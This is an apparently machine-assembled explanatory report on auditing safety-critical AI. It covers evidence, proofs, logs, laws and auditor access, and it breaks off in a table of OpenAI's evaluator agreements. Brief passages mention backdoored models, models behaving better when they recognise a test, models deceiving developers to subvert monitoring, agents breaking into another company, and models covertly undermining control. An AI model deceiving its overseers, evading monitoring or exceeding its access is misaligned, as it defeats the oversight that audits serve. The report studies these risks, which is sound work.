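# Auditing safety-critical AI: proofs, runtime logs, invariants, and audits that are offline, reproducible and non-interactive

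## What an audit of an AI system is and what counts as evidence

In an audit of an AI system, people who are not responsible for the system check whether it meets requirements fixed in advance and document how they checked. Outsiders have long examined company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains this way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than any of these. The gap matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill someone. They range from a small learned controller inside a medical device to a language model with access to a hospital's computers.

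ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current edition of ISO 19011, provides the general vocabulary. It defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging from it how far the audited party fulfils the audit criteria, which are the requirements it is audited against. Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. A developer's letter stating that its pump has never overdosed a patient is relevant, but it becomes evidence only if the auditor can check it.

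There is less agreement on who counts as an external auditor. ISO distinguishes internal audits, audits by interested parties such as customers, and audits by independent bodies such as certifiers and regulators. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires them and "third-party" if they work without its commission, as a regulator or journalist might. In the broad sense, an external auditor is anyone outside the developer who checks the system, which includes both of these groups.

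Developers test their own systems too, often with better access than any outsider will get, but Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why this is not enough. First, a developer may fail to foresee risks that its product creates for others, and a team whose members agree with each other can dismiss its own doubts. Second, the developer has to decide whether a product is too dangerous to release while competing on speed and market position, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. The developer's test results still have value. An external auditor works largely from material the developer produced, but the auditor decides whether that material is good enough.

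An audit also differs from an open-ended evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true; the audits they propose include both. A team that spends a week trying to make a chatbot misbehave is evaluating it. The team may find a danger that a check against fixed requirements would have missed because nobody had thought to list it. But if the team finds nothing, that is weak evidence of safety, because nobody stated beforehand what result would have counted as a failure.

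### From a requirement to a claim

The requirement "the device must be safe" is too vague for any evidence to settle. An auditor must first turn it into claims, which are statements about the system precise enough for evidence to count for or against them.

The following example is invented. An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein in separate doses. A small neural network reads two sensor values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and proposes the size of the change from the last dose. A fixed guard program stands between the network and the pump and can hold a dose back. A logger records each dose. The developer makes two claims:

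- **Change limit:** no proposed change exceeds 1.5 units.
- **Hourly limit:** no 60-minute window contains more than 10 units.

Both translate into mathematics without much trouble. If $f(x_1, x_2)$ is the change that the network proposes for sensor values $x_1$ and $x_2$, the change limit states that $f(x_1, x_2) \le 1.5$ for every $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. If the pump delivers dose $d_i$ at minute $t_i$, the hourly limit states that for every time $t$

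$$\sum_{t-60 \,<\, t_i \,\le\, t} d_i \le 10.$$

The change limit applies to the network alone, before the guard acts, while the hourly limit applies to what the whole device delivers. Meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. Suppose the pump doses every ten minutes, starts from zero and raises the dose by exactly 1.5 units each time, and the guard does nothing. The doses are 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 units. Every change is within the change limit, but after half an hour the patient has received 15 units.

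The claims are also much narrower than the requirement. A network that proposed cutting the dose by 5 units would satisfy the change limit, however badly the patient needed the drug. No claim on the list states that the dose is medically right, and such a claim is hard to write. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA on automation in the cockpit, observe that engineers turn to machine learning largely where they cannot write the desired behaviour as explicit logic. If they could specify the right dose completely, they would hardly need the network. So claims about learned components tend to set limits on the behaviour, and somebody with medical knowledge has to judge whether those limits are right.

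A claim needs evidence and context as well as a number. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a machine-readable record with six fields: an identifier for the property, a plain-language description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence, and the context in which the value holds. The evidence field contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which ties the claim to one version of the model. In Zhao's example, an image classifier keeps an accuracy of 0.85 under a standard attack of stated strength, and the context field names the network design, the test image collection and the software version. For the pump, that field would have to include the sensor scaling and the unit of dose, because a limit of 1.5 gives no protection if the network and the pump use different units.

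Zhao also shows how a broad property can depend on narrower ones. A question-answering system that looks up documents counts as "truthful" only if its data carry an accuracy certificate and its search finds the relevant documents often enough. The rule makes these conditions necessary for truthfulness but not sufficient, because a system could retrieve the right page and still misreport it. Similarly, staying within its two limits does not guarantee that the pump is safe.

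A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. It takes open-ended inputs, and nobody has a specification for it as short as "at most 1.5 units". Its effects also reach beyond the device to files, accounts and other people's machines, so evidence about one run has to capture the model, its prompts, its tools and their surroundings together, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili argues in *NovaFabric* (2026).

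### Matching evidence to claims

The change limit applies to every possible pair of sensor values, and there are far too many pairs to test. A mathematical proof about the network can cover them all, including combinations that no patient has ever produced. The proof holds only within the stated range, so it does not apply if a broken sensor delivers 1.3. It also does not show that the network in the proof is the one in the pump.

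Testing takes less work than a proof but gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 sensor pairs at random, from the same mix that occurs in use, and finds no proposed dose above 1.5 units. If one pair in a thousand led to a violation, the chance of this result would be only about 5%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But with a dose proposed every ten minutes, a rate of one in a thousand would still mean an excessive proposal about once a week.

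Cen and Alur treat audits in general as hypothesis tests of this sort, in which the starting hypothesis serves as a legal presumption. The choice of presumption matters a great deal when the auditor can see only what the developer handed over. A missing month of records hurts the developer if the pump is presumed unsafe, but helps the developer if it is presumed safe.

A log is the set of records that a system writes about its own operation, so it suits claims about the past. From the pump's log, an auditor can add up the doses in every 60-minute window since the device was switched on. One window with 11 units refutes the claim that no window ever contains more than 10. A clean log supports only the claim that no window so far has contained more than 10 units, provided that the logger missed no doses. To show that the hourly limit will hold in the future, the auditor needs evidence about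 the guard program, which will remain in place. Because the guard is fixed and written by people, it may be possible to prove that it enforces the limit.

A re-run tests whether the system would do the same thing again. The auditor feeds the recorded sensor values into a copy of the network and guard and compares the resulting doses with the log. A match supports the claim that this software produced those doses. The auditor can also run an updated version on last year's inputs to see what it would have done. Cen and Alur call audits of past behaviour retrospective and call audits prospective if they are made before deployment or on situations that have not yet arisen. In those terms, a log is retrospective evidence, a proof is prospective evidence, and a re-run can be either.

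An evidence package is the fixed set of files, records and proofs handed to the auditor. For the pump, it would contain at least the network file, the guard's code, the proof of the change limit, the dose log and the recorded sensor values. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal and not an adopted standard despite its subtitle, describes a similar "evidence bundle". Parties can add documents to the bundle but cannot remove any without being noticed, so what was known at the time of approval stays on record.

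### Offline, reproducible, non-interactive

An audit is offline if the auditor works from the evidence package alone, without the live system. It is reproducible if a second competent auditor could repeat it on the same package and get the same result. It is non-interactive if the developer makes one submission and the auditor sends no questions or challenges back. Each property can occur without the others, though people often confuse them because they want all three at once.

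Two auditors could each read the pump's package in a locked room and disagree about whether the developer's hazard analysis is "adequate", as one criterion requires. The audit would be offline but not reproducible, because the criterion leaves the result to the reader's judgement.

An audit can be reproducible even if it is interactive. For example, another auditor picks 200 sensor pairs and sends them to the developer, who returns the network's proposals. If the auditor adds the pairs and proposals to the package, alongside the network file, anyone can run the same pairs through the file and get the same 200 numbers. An audit can also be non-interactive without being offline, as when the developer ships a working pump to a test laboratory and answers no questions afterwards, and the laboratory runs the pump on a bench with its own inputs.

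Working offline helps protect secrets. The developer controls which files to release, the auditor can read them on a computer without a network connection, and no outsider needs a login to a live server. The released files may still include the network's weights (the numbers that training produced), though cryptographic proofs can sometimes establish a fact about a file while keeping the file hidden. An offline audit also doesn't need the original system to be running. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) notes that regulators in clinical trials and similar fields expect a trail they can inspect months or years later, when that system may have been shut down.

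A drawback of an offline audit is that the developer chooses what the auditor sees. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at minimum be able to run their own queries on the system, partly because the answers then definitely come from it, whereas other evidence is less conclusive. An offline audit needs another way to show that its evidence comes from the system. Brundage and colleagues describe a related "completeness problem", which is confirming that the developer has not left out anything material.

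An "offline" replay may still try to use the network. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes an experimental system that records agent runs and replays them with stored model answers. In all ten test scenarios, the replay made no call to a live model. It could still try to use the network because the system did not replace the agents' tool calls with stored answers. Only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion. The exported evidence is meant for outsiders to check with ordinary software, but no independent verifier has tried this yet.

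If an audit is reproducible, a court or an insurer that doubts the auditor can give the package to another one, and an auditor who expects this has a reason to be careful. ISO wants auditors who work independently to reach "similar conclusions in similar circumstances", which is a looser requirement than getting the same result from the same package. Auditors usually examine samples because time is short, as ISO acknowledges in its 2025 draft of the same guidelines, so a reproducible audit must record exactly which windows or sensor pairs the auditor drew. Agreement between auditors doesn't make a result true, because two auditors who use the same faulty script will make the same errors.

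A non-interactive audit depends less on the developer's goodwill. Once the developer has submitted the package, the audit can continue even if the company goes bankrupt or falls out with the auditor, and several regulators can use the same submission. But an auditor who finds an unlabelled column in the log can't ask anyone what it means. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible, but they also want staff interviews and a structured chance for companies to correct factual errors, both of which require conversation. They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding. A fixed package describes a system at one date, so it suits a pump whose software rarely changes far better than a chatbot whose developer alters it every week.

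A search for a standard that defines "offline", "reproducible" and "non-interactive" together found none, but it covered only ISO 19011, and standards for particular industries could still define them. ISO defines a "remote auditing method", which means only that the auditor is somewhere other than the audited site, so a video call to the pump factory would qualify. The 2025 draft uses the phrase "reliable and reproducible audit conclusions" without defining "reproducible". The guidance to the 2018 edition uses "non-interactive" in a different sense. According to the summary in Packt's *Additional guidance for auditors*, it describes an audit without human contact, in which the auditor deals with equipment, facilities and documents. An auditor working alone with a running pump would count as non-interactive in that sense, even if she sent the developer questions the next morning.

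## What laws and safety standards require auditors to examine

Laws on AI audits mostly settle who must keep records and who may see them, but they leave much more open what those records must show. Aircraft software is the main exception, because its rules state how a mathematical proof counts toward certification.

### Which systems the EU AI Act sends to an outside assessor

The European Union's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, if that product needs an outside check before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The infusion pump's network would fall under Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring,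 education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

The Omnibus also delayed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems by a year, to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, attributes the longer delay mainly to technical standards that were not ready. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Cooley reads the exemption as covering later units of the same model. A pump model first sold in early 2028 could therefore ship for years without meeting the Act's logging rules, though medical-device law would still apply to it.

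No outside assessor checks most Annex III systems before sale. Under Article 43(2), the provider (the Act's word for the developer or seller) checks its own quality management and technical documentation, then declares that the system conforms. This applies even to safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, where a failure could hurt many people. Providers of biometric systems, however, can choose self-assessment only if they have applied the official "harmonised" standards or common specifications. Otherwise, as SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* sets out, they must go to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products.

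Products covered by the laws in Annex I of the AI Act follow the assessment procedure in their own product law. For an infusion pump, this means assessment by a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The Omnibus kept that option, provided that the standards or common specifications also cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Cars and aircraft are largely outside the Act and are covered by their own regulations, and the Omnibus moved machinery into the same group.

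### Logs and documents under the Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and show the organisation using the system how it is operating. For remote biometric identification systems, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

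There is no such list for the pump. The appliedAI Institute points out in *Record-keeping* that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and that providers should work this out from their risk assessment and the intended purpose. If a pump logged only delivered doses, an auditor could check the hourly limit. The auditor could not check past proposals against the change limit, because the guard may have held some of them back, and could not replay the network without the sensor values. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether such a log satisfies Article 12.

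*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a fuller log would fall short for systems that people and AI operate together. Developers of these systems usually log inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, but the paper argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible, or from a person who did not supervise as they were supposed to. If a nurse accepted a strange dose because she thought a doctor had approved it, a complete record of the pump's behaviour would not show why she accepted it. The paper's argument concerns what Article 12 ought to mean, and regulators may well require less.

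The Act sets very different retention periods for logs and documents. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality-management records, any decisions by notified bodies and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under Article 19, it must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The organisation using the system has a similar six-month duty under Article 26. The Omnibus did not change Articles 18 and 19.

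An auditor investigating an overdose three years later could therefore still read the developer's design documentation for the pump, but the dose log from that night might have been lawfully deleted. If the hospital held the log, the developer could not have supplied it anyway. An evidence package meant to be useful for years has to include a copy of the logs, made before the minimum retention period ends.

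Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the system's design and the metrics used to test it, and to include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It does not require a mathematical proof or a package that would let someone else re-run the tests. Small and medium-sized companies may submit a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, so an assessor may start with less written evidence about a smaller developer's system than about a larger one's.

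### When an outside body may see the data or the model

The rights of a notified body come from *Annex VII* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes in its online edition. They work as a series of steps:

1. The body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, possibly through a remote connection.
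2. It can require further evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.
3. It can get access to the training and trained models, including their parameters, only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Trade-secret and intellectual-property law continues to apply.

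After approval, the body periodically audits the provider's quality management. It may enter the premises where the provider develops and tests the system, and may run more tests on a system it has certified. The original Act applied all three steps to regulated products such as the pump. The Omnibus added the assessment of quality management and these later audits and inspections.

An auditor needs the network's weights, or a substitute such as a cryptographic proof, to check the pump's proof of the change limit or replay a recorded hour. Annex VII puts access to the weights last, so a body that wanted to begin by running its own verification tool on the network would first have to explain why documents, data and tests were not enough. The developer can hand over the weights voluntarily, which might be the easiest way to settle the matter for a network as small as the pump's, but the annex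 does not require it to do so at the outset.

The procedure is also interactive by design, since the notified body can keep asking for evidence until it is satisfied. The provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor, but it also means that no second body routinely checks whether it would reach the same conclusion from the same submission.

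When providers assess their own systems, the first outsider to see the evidence may be a national market surveillance authority, after the system has been sold. Article 74 of the Act gives these authorities access to the documentation and data sets, and to the source code if checks based on those have proved insufficient.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a language model, by the company that made the model. The exceptions include the products in Annex I. Under the Omnibus, the Office can order a company to provide access to its systems, explain them, and retain the data and documents needed to assess compliance. It can also inspect premises, question staff and appoint independent auditors. A company that supplies misleading information risks a fine. These powers go well beyond those of a notified body, but they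 don't give outside researchers or customers a right of access.

### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own plan

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, passed as Senate Bill 315, covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. The firm says the auditor gets access to the developer's materials, including unredacted versions. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

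Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that California and New York already had disclosure laws for frontier developers, but neither state's law requires an audit. The Illinois law requires developers to publish their safety practices, and an auditor examines whether the company followed its plan. The developer therefore writes much of the standard used to audit it. A vague plan would give the auditor few precise claims to check, and one that promises little would be easy to follow.

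The Act largely leaves the auditing profession to decide what evidence is enough. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company and so stand to gain from more auditing, write in a Korea Times opinion piece that the auditor must work consistently with generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including access to people who understand frontier-model safety. No licence or registry exists for this work. The Malackowskis argue that accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against stated controls but still have to fit model expertise into that method, while AI evaluation laboratories test models but seldom certify compliance. They expect a mature profession to produce "documentation another professional can reproduce", but they do not say the Act requires it.

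The statute's definition of "critical safety incidents" includes cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must report significant safety incidents. But a model that subverted the monitoring might leave no record of it, in which case an auditor who read only the resulting logs would miss the incident.

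### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to be audited

California, by contrast, chose to regulate auditors without requiring developers to have audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws, SB 813 and *AB 1405*, on 9 September 2026. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, from 1 January 2029 anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs in order to comply with state law. Checking only the proof of the pump's change limit would probably not count as a covered audit.

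AB 1405 comes closest of these laws to specifying the product of an audit. Each report must contain:

- the scope and objectives;
- the results and supporting documentation;
- remedies for the deficiencies found;
- an account of whether the audited organisation followed its internal safety standards;
- the limitations of the audit;
- a signed and dated compliance statement.

The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documentation for at least ten years. If an auditor copies six months of raw logs into the file to support a finding, those logs can remain available long after the developer has deleted its own. But the list covers only what a report must contain, so an auditor could fill in every heading after a few interviews. The duty to state limitations at least gives readers some way to notice this.

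SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the agency that they can assess AI risks and choose suitable metrics. If someone sues a company over harm from a model, the fact that it had such an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, though Mondaq notes that the exact meaning of this phrase is unclear. The agency must also let companies reuse audits for substantially similar requirements, which saves money but carries over any gaps in the earlier work.

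Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 of 18 September brought some of the dates forward by about a year. The agency must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. The briefing gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for the opening of the auditor registry, and the correct date can be confirmed only by checking the order. The order also set up a group of experts. The agency must work with them on recommendations, due to the governor by 16 November 2026, about placing verification organisations inside frontier laboratories, having those organisations verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, a government-verified "kill switch", and wider incident reporting that would cover loss of control.

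The group had not reported by early October. Jefferson Public Radio reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that the group will also consider whether to set standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit, a question both states have so far left open. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned in the same report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to meet a legal requirement. A precise standard might make that worse by showing them exactly what the minimum is. But without one, an auditor has little to cite when a developer says that a thin package is enough.

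### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on AI audits, but the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to undergo them. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that an independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at "acceptable levels". OpenAI supports the audits without endorsing the whole bill, and Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September. If the bill passed in this form, auditors would have to judge the protocols themselves as well as whether the company follows them. Such an audit would be more ambitious than the one in Illinois, but less reproducible unless somebody defines "acceptable".

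President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement, on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended, and a board committee that oversees the results. The National Law Review points out that it contains no testing methods, auditor qualifications, reporting requirements or duty to publish. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

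### What aviation accepts as proof

Aviation authorities have dealt with safety-critical software for decades, and their main standard, DO-178C, is far more specific. It grades software from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft. For each level, it lists the objectives developers must meet and the records that must show they met each one. Developers must also archive enough to duplicate, regenerate, retest or modify the software later, which provides much of what a reproducible audit requires.

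A supplement, DO-333, sets out when a mathematical proof can serve as certification evidence. The developer must write the property in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, use a sound method (one that never declares a false property true), and justify every assumption. A proof can then replace some reviews and tests. Other tests must still run on the actual computer, because a fault in the hardware or its configuration could make the property fail even if the proof about the code is correct. Engineers who rely on a tool's output without checking it another way must also qualify the tool, which means giving evidence that it works.

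The pump's guard program would fit this scheme well, but the neural network would not, because DO-178C relies on tracing each piece of code back to a requirement, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a sentence in a specification. Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, have been drafting a process standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. The EU's aviation safety agency published guidance in 2024 on assuring the learning process as well as the finished software. The Omnibus requires future EU aviation rules on AI safety components to take into account the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which include logging.

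### Data recorders in cars and the ISO/IEC work

UN Regulation 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. Each car must carry a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry gives the event, the reason if there is one, the date, the time and the software version. This list is much more specific than anything in Article 12. An investigator can use it to tell whether the system or the person was driving, which a court often needs to know. The recorder does not store camera images, so nobody can replay them through the software to find out why the car braked.

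Under the same regulation, the manufacturer submits a formal package of documents to the approval authority but keeps confidential analysis on its own premises, where assessors may inspect it. It must keep that material available for ten years after production ends. An offline audit of the submitted package alone would miss the confidential analysis.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been drafting a standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which could eventually give Article 12 some of the detail it lacks. Their work on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs, is less advanced. The general standard, IEC 61508, recommends formal methods most strongly for the most critical software, but it advises against using AI to correct faults in all but the least critical software. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report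 from 2024, sorts AI components by whether existing safety standards can cover them fully, partly with extra methods, or not at all. It contains no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a device against it. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Proofs | Logs | Model access | Re-runs | Does it define sufficient evidence? |
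|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notified body | Not required | Automatic; kept at least six months | Data where relevant; model as a last resort | Body can demand tests or run its own | Partly; left to harmonised standards, which are late |
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | Not required | Same | None for outsiders before sale | Provider's own tests | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Left to the auditor | Left to the auditor | Developer's materials, unredacted | Left to the auditor | **No**, although it demands an audit |
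| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Left to the auditor | Supporting documents kept ten years | By agreement | Left to the auditor | **No**; AB 1405 fixes the contents of the report |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | **No**; "acceptable levels" of risk |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | **No**, although it promises an audit |
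| DO-178C with DO-333 | Accepted for stated objectives | Development and test records | Code and records open to the authority | Archive must allow rebuilding and retesting | Yes, for conventional software |
| UN Regulation 157 | Not required | Fixed list of events | Confidential analysis open to inspection | Approval tests; recorder data too sparse for replay | Partly; fixed events and tests, but assessors judge the safety analysis |

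## Arranging access for outside auditors

Where the law gives an auditor no right to see a model, the auditor has to negotiate access. The agreement determines which claims the auditor can test and how much of the evidence anyone else will see.

### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what the auditor can reach. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the system itself, including its weights and the intermediate values it computes, and can fine-tune it (train it a little further). "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the system, such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, as well as help from the developer's technical staff.

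An auditor with black-box access can determine whether the infusion pump delivered an excessive dose on 3,000 stated inputs, but cannot check the change limit, because queries to the whole pump return only the doses that the guard let through. Casper and colleagues describe the same problem with chatbots, where an auditor cannot use queries alone to study a filter separately from the model behind it. Queries are also unreliable for finding a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model to appear only on a secret trigger, because the auditor would have to guess the trigger.

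With the weights, an auditor can search for failures more systematically. For a pair of sensor values $x = (x_1, x_2)$, the weights let the auditor compute the gradient $\nabla f(x)$, the direction in which a small change in the values raises the proposed dose change fastest. The auditor then repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla f(x),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, keeping both values between 0 and 1, until the proposal exceeds 1.5 units or stops rising. For two inputs, an auditor who could query the network without the guard could estimate the gradient with two extra queries per step. For a language model with thousands of words in its prompt, that becomes very expensive.

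With white-box access, an auditor can determine whether the change limit holds by running a verification tool directly on the weights. If the system is a language model, the auditor can fine-tune it to test whether a dangerous ability that the developer trained away comes back easily. But the auditor cannot tell from the weights whether the file they received is the one running in the pump on the ward, or whether a company monitors every copy of a model that its own staff use.

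Auditors can best check claims about what the developer did by examining its documents and data and talking to its staff. For example, an auditor with the training data can check whether it contained the questions later used to test the model. If it did, a high score may only reflect memorization. But the auditor could not tell from the training data how the model will answer a prompt that nobody has tried.

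Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate level of access, "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any computation on a model but cannot copy its weights. This would address a developer's main worry about theft while still letting the auditor compute gradients and fine-tune the model.

### The case for queries

The pump shows why Cen and Alur treat queries as the minimum. Queries test what the device does, and its doses, rather than its weights or design documents, can hurt a patient. Google went further in 2021 when it lobbied the EU on the draft AI Act, saying there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

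Cen and Alur are right that queries are necessary. Casper and colleagues' argument is compatible with this, since an auditor with full white-box access can still run queries. The claim that queries are faithful to actual behaviour is weaker for language models than for pumps, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of outside testing.

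The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally, long before release, and many of them depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

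### Assurance levels and expiry dates

Auditors with deeper access can support more confidence in their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can compare audits. At level 1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information, and takes much of what the company says on trust. Level 2 covers more of how the company operates, so the auditor needs more internal records and conversations with staff. Level 3 requires deeper access over a longer period. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

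The pump shows why the highest level has to assume deception. Suppose the developer sends the auditor a well-behaved network and ships a different one. The proof of the change limit would still hold for the submitted network, and every document might be in order. To rule this out, the auditor would have to take pumps from hospital shelves without warning, read out their software and compare it with the submitted file. Without this check, the audit relies on the developer's honesty and so cannot be evidence of it. Many customers could accept that risk, but it would be too great for two rival governments that used audits to check each other's compliance with a treaty.

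Findings need a validity period because the system, its uses and its surroundings change. A sensible finding about the pump would state an end date and the changes that would invalidate the finding sooner, such as new software or a different sensor. For a frontier model, the period may be very short. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published two versions of its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report because Anthropic was revising the text. It promised a third if further changes materially affected its opinion.

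### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes the broadest known agreement for a frontier developer, which gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network).

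Anthropic excludes the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share even this, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR, including colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. Apart from these restrictions, Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

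Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the parties defined beforehand. According to the announcement, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted information. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

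METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers:

- First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
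- Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. His objection is strongest if readers take METR's report as a verdict on the whole company, since six people can check a few precise claims thoroughly.

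### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe their scope. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of OpenAI's wording.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
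|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developer's control | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by scoring its attempts | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, is not yet final |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |
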